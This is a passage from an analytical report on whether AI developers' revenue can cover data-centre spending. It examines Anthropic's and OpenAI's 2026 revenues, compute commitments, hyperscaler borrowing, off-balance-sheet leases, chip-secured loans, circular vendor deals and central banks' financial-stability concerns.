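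Cahn's own figures illustrate how large a gap this allows. Suppose chips start earning the year after purchase and last five years. Revenue of $328 billion in 2026 would then be enough to keep all purchases from 2023 to 2025 on course to pay for themselves, even though new data centres cost $861 billion in 2026. If purchases then stayed level, required revenue would still rise 39% a year, to $1.72 trillion in 2031. If purchases kept growing 1.7-fold a year, required revenue would reach about $6.5 trillion in 2031.

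## How much does AI earn, and is revenue catching up?

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had combined revenue of about $27 billion, roughly 5.5 times as much as a year earlier. Over the same year, the four largest spenders increased their capital expenditure by a factor of 1.84, to just over $210 billion a quarter. The two developers' revenue rose from about 4% of that spending to about 13%. If both growth rates continued, revenue would exceed the spending in a little under two years, but revenue growth has already begun to slow.

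### What the two developers earn

Anthropic's figures are the more reliable, because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. It submitted its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026) on October 26 and amended it twice in November, before completing the sale at $83 a share (Anthropic, 2026). The first amendment added third-quarter results, which *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) describes in detail. The 2026 figures are still unaudited.

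OpenAI has postponed its stock market listing until 2027, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Its financial results reach the public through leaks. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* first reported the third-quarter revenue, which an unnamed source gave to reporters. The loss figures come from documents that the Wall Street Journal saw and that Dina (2026) summarised in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*.

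| $ billions | Q3 2025 | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue | 1.4 | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| OpenAI, revenue | about 3.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 10 |
| Both | about 4.9 | 10.4 | 18.3 | 27 |
| Anthropic, operating profit | – | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| OpenAI, adjusted operating profit | – | – | −10.1 | −10.9 |

Subtracting Anthropic's second-quarter figures from its first-half totals gives its first-quarter figures, which match the press figures from the spring almost exactly. In May, *Can the Market Absorb Three Trillion-Dollar IPOs?* (Gee, 2026) gave first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion for Anthropic and $5.7 billion for OpenAI. OpenAI's figure is also consistent with the later report that its revenue grew 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter.

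Anthropic's revenue nearly covers its operating costs. It attributes its third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Of its $23.3 billion net loss, $21.9 billion is an accounting charge, mostly for the rising value of notes that investors can convert into shares. OpenAI, by contrast, spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue in the quarter, even on its own adjusted measure.

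Anthropic's revenue is spread across many customers, though a few provide a large share. According to Sacra, the five largest provided about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and no customer provided more than 10%. The top five's share fell to 21% in the third quarter. More than 11,900 customers spent at least $100,000 each over 12 months, for a total of $26.1 billion, or 74% of revenue, implying total revenue of about $35 billion for that period.

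### What the headline figures count

That is less than half of the best-known figure for Anthropic, a run rate of $81 billion at the end of October. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, the company multiplies the last 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adds one month of subscription fees multiplied by 12. For a company growing this quickly, the result is a better guide to current sales than the past year's revenue, but an unusually good month inflates it. Anthropic warns that holidays can also move the figure and that it may include charges to customers later found to have broken its usage rules. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives a steadier figure of $68 billion. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives $40 billion, compared with a run rate of about $50 billion at the end of September.

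Adding cloud revenue to AI developers' sales can count the same money twice. If a business pays Anthropic $1 for AI services and Anthropic pays Amazon 60 cents of it for computing, the two companies report $1.60 of revenue, but the customer has spent only $1. Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion in the third quarter, and Google's rose 103%. Both companies sell computing to Anthropic, and Amazon does not disclose how much of its growth came from Anthropic.

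Some of the cloud companies' AI revenue does not come from end customers. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion in 2025, and that close to half of those costs went to Microsoft. Microsoft therefore received more from OpenAI than OpenAI received from all its customers, and investors covered the difference. The developers' own sales are a better starting point for a comparison with required revenue. They exclude sales by smaller developers and AI services that cloud companies sell directly to other businesses, so $27 billion a quarter underestimates what end customers spend.

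Backlog, the value of contracts that a supplier has signed but not yet fulfilled, consists of buyers' commitments and does not necessarily prove future demand. A few AI developers have made very large commitments. Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments total $900.9 billion, nearly all of it for compute and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026). About $121 billion of this is for Google's cloud. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026).

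Whether suppliers collect this money depends on Anthropic's future sales. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion in the 12 months to September 2027, slightly more than a year's revenue at its third-quarter pace. Over the following three and a quarter years, its commitments average about $117 billion a year. If it spent two thirds of its revenue on compute, it would need revenue of about $176 billion a year to meet them, a little over twice its current run rate. At the end of September, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, enough to cover roughly the first two years of commitments. Some contracts require Anthropic to pay for capacity even if it doesn't use it.

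OpenAI's suppliers carry more risk. Gee cites projections from OpenAI's confidential accounts, reported in April, that the company will spend $121 billion on compute and lose $85 billion in 2028, and will not break even until after 2030. A contract with OpenAI is therefore partly a bet that investors will keep funding the company. Using that contract as evidence of demand to justify further investment would be circular.

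Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are also hard to compare because the two developers record sales through cloud partners differently. In an example from Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*, a customer buys $1 worth of AI output through a cloud company. Anthropic counts the whole dollar as revenue and the partner's cut as a cost, while OpenAI counts only its own share, about 20 cents. Anthropic's lead over OpenAI is therefore smaller than it appears in the reported figures.

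The difference also affects the total. For illustration, if $1 billion of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue came from 20% shares of partner sales, customers would have paid $5 billion for those services, and total spending on OpenAI's models would have been $14 billion instead of $10 billion. OpenAI has not published the actual amount. Required revenue measures spending by end customers, and Anthropic's method comes closer to that.

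### When revenue could meet the requirement

By Cahn's method, all the data-centre equipment bought from 2023 to 2026 needs to bring in $672 billion a year if chips last five years. The two developers' third-quarter revenue comes to $108 billion a year, so it would have to grow 6.2-fold. It grew 48% between the second and third quarters. At a steady rate, the wait is:

**quarters needed = log(required revenue ÷ current revenue) ÷ log(quarterly growth factor)**

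At 48% growth a quarter, revenue would reach the required rate in 4.7 quarters, around October 2027. If growth halved to 24%, revenue would reach it only a year later, in October 2028. At 12%, it would take until autumn 2030.

However, the requirement will rise as companies keep buying chips. The table compares revenue with the requirement over time, assuming that equipment starts earning the year after purchase. The revenue rows include only OpenAI and Anthropic.

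| $ billions a year | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Required if purchases stay at the 2026 level | 330 | 670 | 1,020 | 1,320 | 1,550 | 1,720 |
| Required if purchases grow 1.7-fold a year | 330 | 670 | 1,260 | 2,210 | 3,790 | 6,490 |
| Revenue, growing 48% a quarter | 95 | 460 | 2,200 | 10,500 | – | – |
| Revenue, growing 24% a quarter | 89 | 230 | 550 | 1,300 | 3,050 | 7,190 |
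| Revenue, growing 12% a quarter | 86 | 160 | 250 | 400 | 620 | 970 |

At the recent pace, revenue passes the requirement in 2028 whether chip purchases keep growing or level off. That pace cannot last much longer, since by 2029 it would bring the two companies revenue equal to more than a sixth of what the world's workers earn. At half the pace, revenue about matches the requirement in 2029 if purchases level off, but only passes it in 2031 if they keep growing. At a quarter of the pace, revenue grows 57% a year and would never catch up with purchases growing 70% a year. Continued growth in compute therefore makes the revenue target much harder to reach.

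Even revenue growth well below the recent pace would be historically unusual. Gee describes a study by Michael Mauboussin and Dan Callahan that compared OpenAI's forecasts with the records of US public companies since 1950. OpenAI had projected that its revenue would grow from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $145 billion in 2029, or 108% a year. No company grew that fast in any of the roughly 18,900 five-year records for companies that started at a similar size. OpenAI's forecast of $200 billion for 2030 implies growth of 73% a year from its 2025 revenue, and no company that started larger had grown that fast either.

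So far OpenAI has grown much faster than that second rate. Its revenue almost tripled in the past year, and Anthropic's grew 12-fold. The historical record has been a poor guide to both companies' early growth, but it may be a better one once they are larger, because no company has kept up such growth from a base of tens of billions of dollars. Even if OpenAI earned $200 billion in 2030, that would be only about 13% of the revenue required that year with level purchases, and Anthropic and other sellers would have to earn the rest.

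In late 2026, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, made a far more optimistic forecast of a $1 trillion run rate by the end of 2027. The latest run rates for OpenAI and Anthropic add up to about $131 billion. Their combined run rate would have to grow 15.6% a month to reach $1 trillion in the 14 months from the end of October. Anthropic would have to grow 19.7% a month to reach it alone.

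Recent growth has come close to the lower figure. The two developers' quarterly revenue grew by an average of about 14% a month between the second and third quarters, and Anthropic's run rate rose by about 14% in October. If both companies kept growing at 14% a month, their combined run rate would be about $820 billion at the end of 2027 and would pass $1 trillion in February 2028. At 7% a month, it would pass $1 trillion in the spring of 2029. For the forecast to hold, the two companies would have to speed up slightly and then keep up that pace for over a year while their sales grow more than sevenfold.

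Anthropic's growth has been less steady than these averages suggest. In July, Cahn mentioned a rumoured run rate of $60 billion. If the rumour was right, the run rate rose only about 18% by the end of September, to roughly $71 billion, and then almost as much again in October alone. Extrapolating from October would therefore give a much higher forecast than extrapolating from the summer.

### Will customers keep buying more?

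The main reason for doubt is that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, considers whether demand for Anthropic's products, including its coding agent Claude Code, might be nearing saturation. If so, Anthropic could struggle to pay for the compute it has ordered. But OpenAI's growth rose from 18% to nearly 50% in the same quarter, so some of Anthropic's slowdown may reflect competition for customers. Together, the two companies added $8.7 billion of quarterly revenue in the third quarter, compared with $7.8 billion in the second. Anthropic's strong October also makes saturation less likely.

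Coding agents are the clearest source of paid demand, though Cahn thought in July that another product breakthrough of that kind would be needed to justify the investment in AI. The number of Anthropic customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from more than 950 to more than 11,900 in a year. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much in total. Agents also use more compute than chat products, which raises the developer's costs along with its sales.

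Price competition can hold revenue down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, so revenue rose by $5.4 billion instead of $6.0 billion. The loss is modest so far, and lower prices presumably brought in some of the extra usage. OpenAI also cut prices aggressively, which seems to have helped its revenue recover.

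Gee argues that some demand exists only because developers sell below the price that would maximise their profit, with investors covering the difference. He compares this to the early years of ride-sharing, when subsidised fares attracted passengers who later would not pay the full cost. In April he also thought the developers' gross margins appeared to be negative. Anthropic's accounts have since shown an operating profit for the second quarter, which it could not have made if it had lost money on each sale. Gee's description still fits OpenAI better, as its losses exceed its revenue.

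Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, could push prices down further. Gee reported in April that models from five developers, four of them Chinese, matched or beat closed models on many public benchmarks and could cost 70 to 500 times less to run per unit of text. Closed models still led in professional coding work, and many businesses preferred a managed service. Anthropic's quarterly revenue has more than tripled since the first quarter of 2026, so cheaper models have not yet stopped customers from paying more for better ones, but cheaper models could still limit what developers charge for routine tasks.

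Rising sales show that businesses expect AI to be useful, but they are weaker evidence that it has made them more productive. The two developers' combined run rate already equals about 45% of the yearly gain to the US economy that Acemoglu expected from AI after ten years. They sell worldwide, which weakens the comparison, but either AI is more valuable than he predicted or customers are paying for benefits they have yet to see. If the benefits don't appear, spending could fall quickly. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from usage, with a smaller part from subscriptions, so many customers can cut their bills by using the models less.

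## Who is paying for the gap between spending and revenue?

Until recently, the hyperscalers could cover most of the gap between AI spending and AI revenue with cash from older businesses such as advertising, retail and ordinary cloud services. During 2026 their spending outgrew that cash, and they now borrow a rising share of the money.

### When spending outruns cash

Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in minus its capital expenditure. A profitable company can have negative free cash flow because depreciation spreads the cost of new chips over several years. According to Rijo's report on Alphabet's third-quarter results, the company made a profit of $26.2 billion but had free cash flow of −$9.1 billion. Since its capital expenditure was $51.4 billion, its operations must have brought in about $42 billion.

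*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability* (Puga and colleagues, 2026), published in the European Central Bank's November financial stability review, found the same pattern across the industry. Free cash flow had turned negative this year at most US hyperscalers, although their earnings had so far broadly kept pace with expectations, according to Croucher's (2026) account of the analysis in *The AI crash is what the revolution needs*. The shortfall therefore comes from how fast the companies are building, not from weakness in their existing businesses.

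The ECB also cites forecasts that the biggest US technology companies could spend a cumulative total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030. This implies that their spending would be almost level after 2027. If the total covers the five hyperscalers from 2025 to 2030, subtracting their actual and expected spending through 2027 leaves about $1,080 billion a year for 2028 to 2030, compared with an estimated $1,090 billion in 2027. If the count starts in 2026, it leaves about $1,200 billion a year. Growth in compute purchases would then come mainly from better chips. Extending the compute trend to 2030 therefore assumes much more spending than these forecasts contain.

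The more quickly the companies' own cash flow rises, the less outside money faster growth would need. In the table below, the five companies' cash flow equals their spending in 2026, roughly as Epoch AI projected in June, and then grows 20% a year, a rate chosen only for illustration.

| $ billions | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow | 795 | 950 | 1,140 | 1,370 | 1,650 |
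| Spending, growing 1.7-fold a year | 795 | 1,350 | 2,300 | 3,910 | 6,640 |
| Outside money needed | 0 | 400 | 1,150 | 2,530 | 4,990 |
| Spending, level after 2027 | 795 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| Outside money needed | 0 | 140 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, the five companies will need about $9 trillion in outside funding over four years. If it levels off after 2027, they will need some outside funding that year and can then pay for everything themselves. Interest, dividends and share buybacks would increase the amount needed in both cases. Faster growth in AI revenue would reduce it, but if spending keeps growing 1.7-fold a year, cash flow would have to grow 70% a year to close the gap completely.

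### Bonds and private credit

A corporate bond is the simplest way to borrow. The company sells the bond to investors, pays interest for a fixed number of years and then repays the sum. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds on October 30, 2025, and investors placed orders for $125 billion, according to IESE Insight, a business school publication. Meta paid 0.98 percentage points more than the US government on the 30-year bonds and 1.10 points on the 40-year bonds. Alphabet raised $25 billion the following month and later sold a 100-year bond.

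Oracle depends more heavily on borrowing. It sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025 and $30 billion in February 2026. Wachter and Wachter describe a $50 billion financing programme, also from February 2026, which Oracle sized for the data centres it plans to build in its 2027 fiscal year. The $50 billion is close to half of what they expect Oracle to spend in 2027.

Borrowing has grown quickly. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, puts the hyperscalers' bond sales in 2025 at over $100 billion in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026). The US Federal Reserve, which counts a wider group of borrowers, found that companies had issued more than $680 billion of debt tied to advanced computing in 2026 by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion*). This was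 about 31% of the debt issued in 2026 by non-financial companies with good credit ratings, up from less than 6% in 2023. If it doubled while other borrowing stayed the same, its share would reach about 47%.

Lenders have started to charge for the risk. The BIS reports that the price of insurance against a hyperscaler's default rose as the companies borrowed more, especially for those with lower ratings. The ECB also found that hyperscalers were paying a larger premium on their bonds. Neither finding suggests that lenders are about to stop lending, but concern about AI has grown quickly. In the Fed's survey of 23 market participants, the share who named AI as a notable risk to the financial system rose from half in May to 87% by the autumn.

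Companies also borrow through private credit, which is loans from investment funds made outside the public bond market. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) cites a Morgan Stanley projection that hyperscalers' additional computing needs from 2025 to 2028 would require $2.9 trillion of investment, with more than half coming from outside the companies. Debt would supply about 40% of the total. Roughly $800 billion of that debt would come from private credit, $200 billion from ordinary corporate bonds and $150 billion from structured finance, in which a financier pools the income from many assets and sells claims on it. The rest of the outside money would have to come from new shareholders and partners.

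Morgan Stanley made that projection in 2025, before the largest increases in spending plans. The five hyperscalers alone will spend about $2.3 trillion in the three years to 2027, according to current guidance and estimates.

### How Meta's Hyperion site stays off its books

Private credit often goes to a special-purpose company, which exists only to own one project and borrow for it. Meta's Hyperion data centre in Louisiana is the largest project financed this way so far, and Van Nieuwerburgh explains the financing in detail.

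Meta owned the whole project, then sold 80% of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion. Their joint venture, Beignet, borrowed $27 billion in October 2025 towards a total investment of about $30 billion. Meta will be the only tenant, and its rent will pay the lenders. It has agreed to five successive four-year leases, running from 2029, when the site should open, to 2049, when the debt falls due.

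At each renewal date, Meta can give up part or all of the site. The venture then offers that part for sale, and if it sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta pays the difference. This promise, called a residual value guarantee, gives lenders much of the security of a 20-year lease while letting Meta leave after four years. It also helped the debt earn an A+ rating, one notch below Meta's own.

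Under US accounting rules, Meta's balance sheet shows neither the future rent nor the guarantee. Meta will owe the rent if it stays and any shortfall if it leaves. The shortfall would probably be largest when Meta most wanted to leave, because weak demand for AI would make the site less useful to Meta and harder to sell.

Meta pays for this flexibility. The debt yields 6.58%, which Van Nieuwerburgh estimates is at least one percentage point more than Meta would have paid on its own bonds, or over $5 billion in extra interest. In exchange, Meta keeps the debt out of its accounts, where it might have hurt Meta's credit rating and led investors to value the company less like a software company. If the venture repaid the $27 billion with interest in equal instalments over the 20 years of leases, the payments would be about $2.5 billion a year, ignoring interest that builds up before 2029. That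 is less than 2% of Meta's planned capital expenditure for 2026, so Meta can easily afford one such site, but the payments would add up if it had many.

Debt pays for about 90% of Hyperion, whereas it made up 25% of the capital on Meta's own balance sheet at the end of 2025. If the site lost a tenth of its value, the owners' stake would be gone and the lenders would rely on Meta's guarantee.

The $30 billion probably does not include the chips. At Van Nieuwerburgh's typical costs, the buildings and power equipment for a two-gigawatt site like Hyperion come to about $26 billion, and the computing equipment would add another $56 billion. He finds that hyperscalers tend to buy the computing equipment with their own money, while outside lenders pay for buildings and power, often covering 70% to 80% of the cost. If money became tight, Meta would still owe rent on the buildings, but it could buy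 fewer chips. Chips, which directly add compute, are therefore the easiest part of the budget to cut.

### Promises that are not yet debt

A hyperscaler can also sign a lease for a data centre that someone else has yet to finish. Wachter and Wachter found that Microsoft's signed leases that had not yet begun rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $155.1 billion in December and $196.6 billion in March 2026. These leases start at various dates up to Microsoft's 2031 fiscal year. Microsoft records a lease as a liability only when the building comes into use, so a lease it signs in 2026 for a building that opens in 2029 adds nothing to its reported debt for three years.

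The developer can immediately show the lease to lenders as evidence of future income and borrow the money to build. The BIS calls such arrangements "shadow borrowing" because the hyperscaler has promised payments much like those on a loan, while another company carries the debt. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'* that Puga and colleagues take the same view of the economics.

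Two central banks have tried to add up these promises. The Fed looked at Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle. It counted more than $1 trillion in leases that had not begun, plus more than $2 trillion in guarantees and take-or-pay contracts. A take-or-pay contract obliges the buyer to pay for an agreed amount even if it uses less. The ECB counted more than $4 trillion across the same seven companies and Anthropic.

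Anthropic's commitments of about $900 billion may account for most of the difference, although the ECB's count stops in June and the two banks used different methods.

Both totals add up payments over many years without discounting them, so they are not equivalent to $3 trillion or $4 trillion of hidden debt. If $3 trillion fell due in equal parts over ten years, it would be worth about $2.2 trillion today at an interest rate of 6%. The Fed warns against comparing the figures directly with debt. A company may never have to pay anything on a guarantee. The totals can also count the same computing more than once. For example, Anthropic promises to pay Google for cloud services, and Google promises to pay Broadcom for the chips that will provide them.

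The promises are still large compared with the companies' reported borrowing. Fed governor Michael Barr expected the debt on the seven companies' balance sheets to exceed $800 billion by the end of 2026. The ECB says that if earnings disappointed, companies could gradually have to recognise the debt behind the build-out that is not on their balance sheets. This would raise their measured leverage and hurt their credit ratings, and so make new borrowing more expensive.

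Leases that have not begun are useful evidence for projecting compute over the next few years, because the buyer has committed to space for more chips and cancelling would be expensive. They are much weaker evidence about 2030, since a company that has promised large rents may have less money left for the next round of building.

### Loans secured on chips

Neoclouds have no advertising or retail business to draw on, so many borrow against their chips. CoreWeave, the largest, borrowed $2.3 billion in 2023 with its Nvidia chips as security and arranged to borrow up to $7.5 billion more in 2024. If a borrower fails to repay, the lender can take the chips and sell or rent them. Van Nieuwerburgh compares this to lending against aircraft, but chips become obsolete much sooner and their resale value is uncertain.

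An example shows how little room for error there can be. Suppose a neocloud buys $100 million of chips with a $75 million loan, repaid in five equal yearly instalments plus interest. Suppose also that the value of its chips falls in line with improvements in the price-performance of new ones. Epoch AI estimates that price-performance improves by 49% a year, with an upper estimate of 66%.

| $ millions | Purchase | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
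|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan still owed | 75 | 60 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| Value of the chips, at 49% | 100 | 67 | 45 | 30 | 20 |
| Value of the chips, at 66% | 100 | 60 | 36 | 22 | 13 |

At the central estimate, the chips are worth about as much as the neocloud owes after two years and again after three. They are worth less than the remaining loan from the second year on if the higher estimate is right. The shortage of computing in 2026 has kept rents for older chips higher than this calculation implies, but a lender would need to sell the chips mainly when customers had stopped renting them.

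Makers of AI chips often take on part of this risk by guaranteeing the resale value of chips that customers use as security for loans, according to a Fed finding summarised by Yicai (2026), a Chinese business news outlet. In the example, a chip maker that had guaranteed a resale value of $45 million after two years would owe $9 million if the chips sold for $36 million. It would probably face many such claims at once, while its own sales were falling. The guarantee makes lenders more willing to finance purchases today, but it ties the chip maker's finances to those of its customers.

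### Circular deals

A circular deal goes further than a guarantee because the supplier invests in or lends to a customer, which then buys the supplier's products. Three such deals from late 2025 took different forms.

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion in stages as OpenAI deployed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. In February 2026, OpenAI announced a funding round that included $30 billion from Nvidia, less than a third of the original maximum.

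AMD offered shares instead of cash. In October 2025, it gave OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for one cent each. OpenAI earns this right in steps as it deploys up to 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches targets, the last of which is $600. At that price, the shares would be worth $96 billion. In effect, AMD is offering a large discount on its chips, and its existing shareholders pay for it by owning a smaller part of the company.

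In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion. Anthropic committed to buying $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud. Amazon and Google also own stakes in Anthropic and sell it computing.

| | Cash | Shares | Chips and computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and OpenAI | Nvidia → OpenAI → cloud companies → Nvidia | OpenAI → Nvidia | Nvidia → cloud companies → OpenAI |
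| AMD and OpenAI | OpenAI and its cloud companies → AMD | AMD → OpenAI | AMD → OpenAI and its cloud companies |
| Nvidia, Microsoft and Anthropic | Nvidia and Microsoft → Anthropic → Microsoft → Nvidia | Anthropic → Nvidia and Microsoft | Nvidia → Microsoft → Anthropic |

The arrows simplify the arrangements. The companies mix this money with funds from customers and other investors, so no one can trace a particular dollar from Nvidia to OpenAI and back.

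### How one dollar becomes several companies' revenue

Suppose an outside investor buys $1 of new shares in an AI developer that has no customers yet. The developer spends the dollar on cloud computing. The cloud company spends 60 cents of it on chips, and the chip maker pays 15 cents to the factories that make them.

| Payment | Amount | Revenue recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Investor to developer | $1.00 | none |
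| Developer to cloud company | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Cloud company to chip maker | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| Chip maker to factories | $0.15 | $0.15 |
| Total | | $1.75 |

The three suppliers report a combined $1.75 of revenue, though no end customer has paid anything. Sales add up this way along any supply chain, but an end customer usually pays first. Here the developer pays with money it has raised, and it has to keep raising more until payments from its own customers can replace it.

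If the chip maker itself invests $1, it soon gets 60 cents back in chip sales and has 45 cents left after paying the factories. For a net outlay of 55 cents, it can report 60 cents of revenue and a stake in the developer that cost $1. If it kept reinvesting what was left each time, the original dollar would eventually support $1.82 of cloud revenue (1 ÷ (1 − 0.45)) and $1.09 of chip sales.

Reported profits can also rise. If new investors valued the developer 50% higher, the chip maker could record a gain of 50 cents without receiving any cash. Alphabet and Amazon already record such gains on a large scale. According to Lichtenberg's article on the ECB, their "other income" comes from revaluing their stakes in Anthropic.

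### Ordinary vendor finance, or demand that depends on funding?

Suppliers in many industries help finance their customers' purchases. Carmakers lend to car buyers, and aircraft makers arrange leases. A chip maker may understand AI demand better than a bank, and by investing early it can help a developer build capacity before the developer has the sales to pay for it. On this view, a circular deal brings forward a build-out that the developer's customers will eventually pay for, and the supplier earns a return for taking the risk.

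The ECB is more concerned that these deals distort the evidence of demand. Puga and colleagues write that they "inflate the expected revenues of both the chipmaker and the service provider", because a company's own financing creates part of the demand it reports. ECB vice-president Boris Vujčić writes in the foreword to the bank's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing makes "intrinsic demand hard to gauge". If the funding stopped, the demand that relied on it would disappear too.

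The same kind of deal can be ordinary vendor finance with one developer and a much riskier bet with another, depending on whether the developer's customers can take over the payments. Anthropic's customers are close to being able to do so, because its revenue nearly covers its operating costs and outside money mostly speeds up its growth. Investors still paid for just over half of OpenAI's spending in the third quarter.

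So far, the sums are small compared with the whole market. Nvidia's $30 billion for OpenAI equals about 7% of what Nvidia earns from data centres in a year at its latest quarterly rate. OpenAI's adjusted operating loss in the third quarter equals about 5% of the four largest spenders' capital expenditure. Even if all of that loss had gone to suppliers, it could account for only a small part of current chip spending.

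Plans for future spending depend more on the developers' ability to raise money. Wachter and Wachter base their 2027 spending estimate for Amazon partly on commitments by OpenAI to use 2 gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips and by Anthropic to use 5 gigawatts. OpenAI projects a 2028 loss equal to about 70% of its compute bill for that year, so investors would have to cover most of that bill.

Nvidia seems to be growing more cautious. Croucher reports that the company, which has also backed customers' data-centre loans, now says it will be "disciplined and selective" about such support. If Nvidia holds to that, its future sales will better reflect what customers can afford, but some of the more indebted buyers may order less.

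### What borrowing does to the investment assumption

Borrowing lets compute grow for longer than the companies' own cash would allow. It also changes how spending responds to bad news. Leaving aside cash reserves and payments to shareholders:

**capital expenditure = cash from operations + new borrowing − payments on existing debt**

Debt lets a company spend more, but it also makes that spending more vulnerable to a fall in cash flow or a loss of new loans. A company with $100 billion in cash from operations that borrows $40 billion and pays $10 billion on its existing debt can spend $130 billion. If its cash flow falls by 10% and lenders refuse new loans, it can spend only $80 billion, a drop of 38%. Spending by a company that had never borrowed would fall by only 10%, from $100 billion to $90 billion.

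The equation also shows that borrowing the same amount each year doesn't make spending grow. A company that borrows $40 billion every year can spend more than it otherwise could, but payments on the accumulated debt slowly reduce its spending. In the earlier table, where spending grows 1.7-fold a year, the outside money needed at least roughly doubles each year after 2027. The investment assumption therefore requires lenders to keep increasing what they lend for several years.

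Refinancing is a bigger risk for special-purpose companies and neoclouds than for the hyperscalers. The BIS notes that most of the hyperscalers' bonds run for more than five years, which secures funding for projects that take years to build. Higher interest rates would also be only a modest problem for them. Replacing $1 trillion of debt at a rate one percentage point higher would cost $10 billion a year, little more than 1% of the five companies' planned spending for 2026. Special-purpose companies and neoclouds have smaller financial buffers, and the BIS warns that trouble could start when they need to refinance. Central banks have been raising interest rates, and the ECB reports that markets expect further increases.

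Slok (2026), in a paper for the ECB's annual central-banking forum, argues that pension funds, insurers and sovereign wealth funds are providing more of the money than in earlier booms. This may help, because a pension fund that has to pay out in 20 years can hold the debt of a 20-year data centre without worrying about a sudden withdrawal, whereas a bank's depositors can ask for their money at any time. That makes a classic bank run less likely, but it doesn't make the data centre more valuable. Long loans can also outlast the assets they financed, which the ECB lists as a resemblance to 2008, and that danger is greatest when the loans are secured by chips.

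The Fed found that the largest US bank holding companies have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology firms, data-centre developers, private credit vehicles and utilities. High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lending vehicles often hold the riskier parts of data-centre debt. Barr warned that a change in investors' mood can lead to heavier selling when it is hard to tell who holds the risk.

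Central banks have grown more concerned during the year. In January, *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), a BIS bulletin, described the risks to financial stability as moderate, although share prices had risen far beyond what debt markets implied. By November, the Fed had given data-centre borrowing its own section in its stability report for the first time, and the ECB was drawing parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to call AI financing a systemic risk, and that researchers should ask under what conditions it could become one.

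One such condition is that many borrowers depend on the same sales. Chicago Booth's *Money turning into pixels* points out that an investor may hold technology shares, infrastructure funds, private credit and property debt and think of them as separate, although all may rely on future demand for AI. Circular deals increase this shared dependence. If OpenAI could not raise its next funding round, its cloud suppliers would lose a customer, the developers who built for them might lose rent, and Nvidia would lose sales and part of the value of its stake.

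A projection that treats borrowers' failures as independent risks will greatly underestimate the chance of a large shortfall in spending. If five borrowers each had an independent 10% chance of failing in a given year, all five would fail in the same year once in 100,000 years. If the same fall in AI demand would cause all five to fail, that could happen once in ten years.

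## Does heavy investment show that the returns will come?

AI companies need future sales to repay what they borrow. The companies placing the orders know more about those sales than outsiders do, because they see their own usage data, contracts and unreleased models. One could therefore argue that they wouldn't spend so much unless profits were likely.

A forum post, *The biggest bet in history*, takes this argument further. It estimates that the hardware the five hyperscalers are buying between 2024 and 2027 has to earn about $667 billion a year in gross profit, $417 billion to cover the hardware's loss of value and $250 billion to give investors a 15% return. The post concludes that because the companies are risking real money, they must expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most work people do, to arrive soon. But the $667 billion is what the companies need to earn,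 and they could be spending for reasons other than a belief that they will earn it.

### From spending to expected productivity

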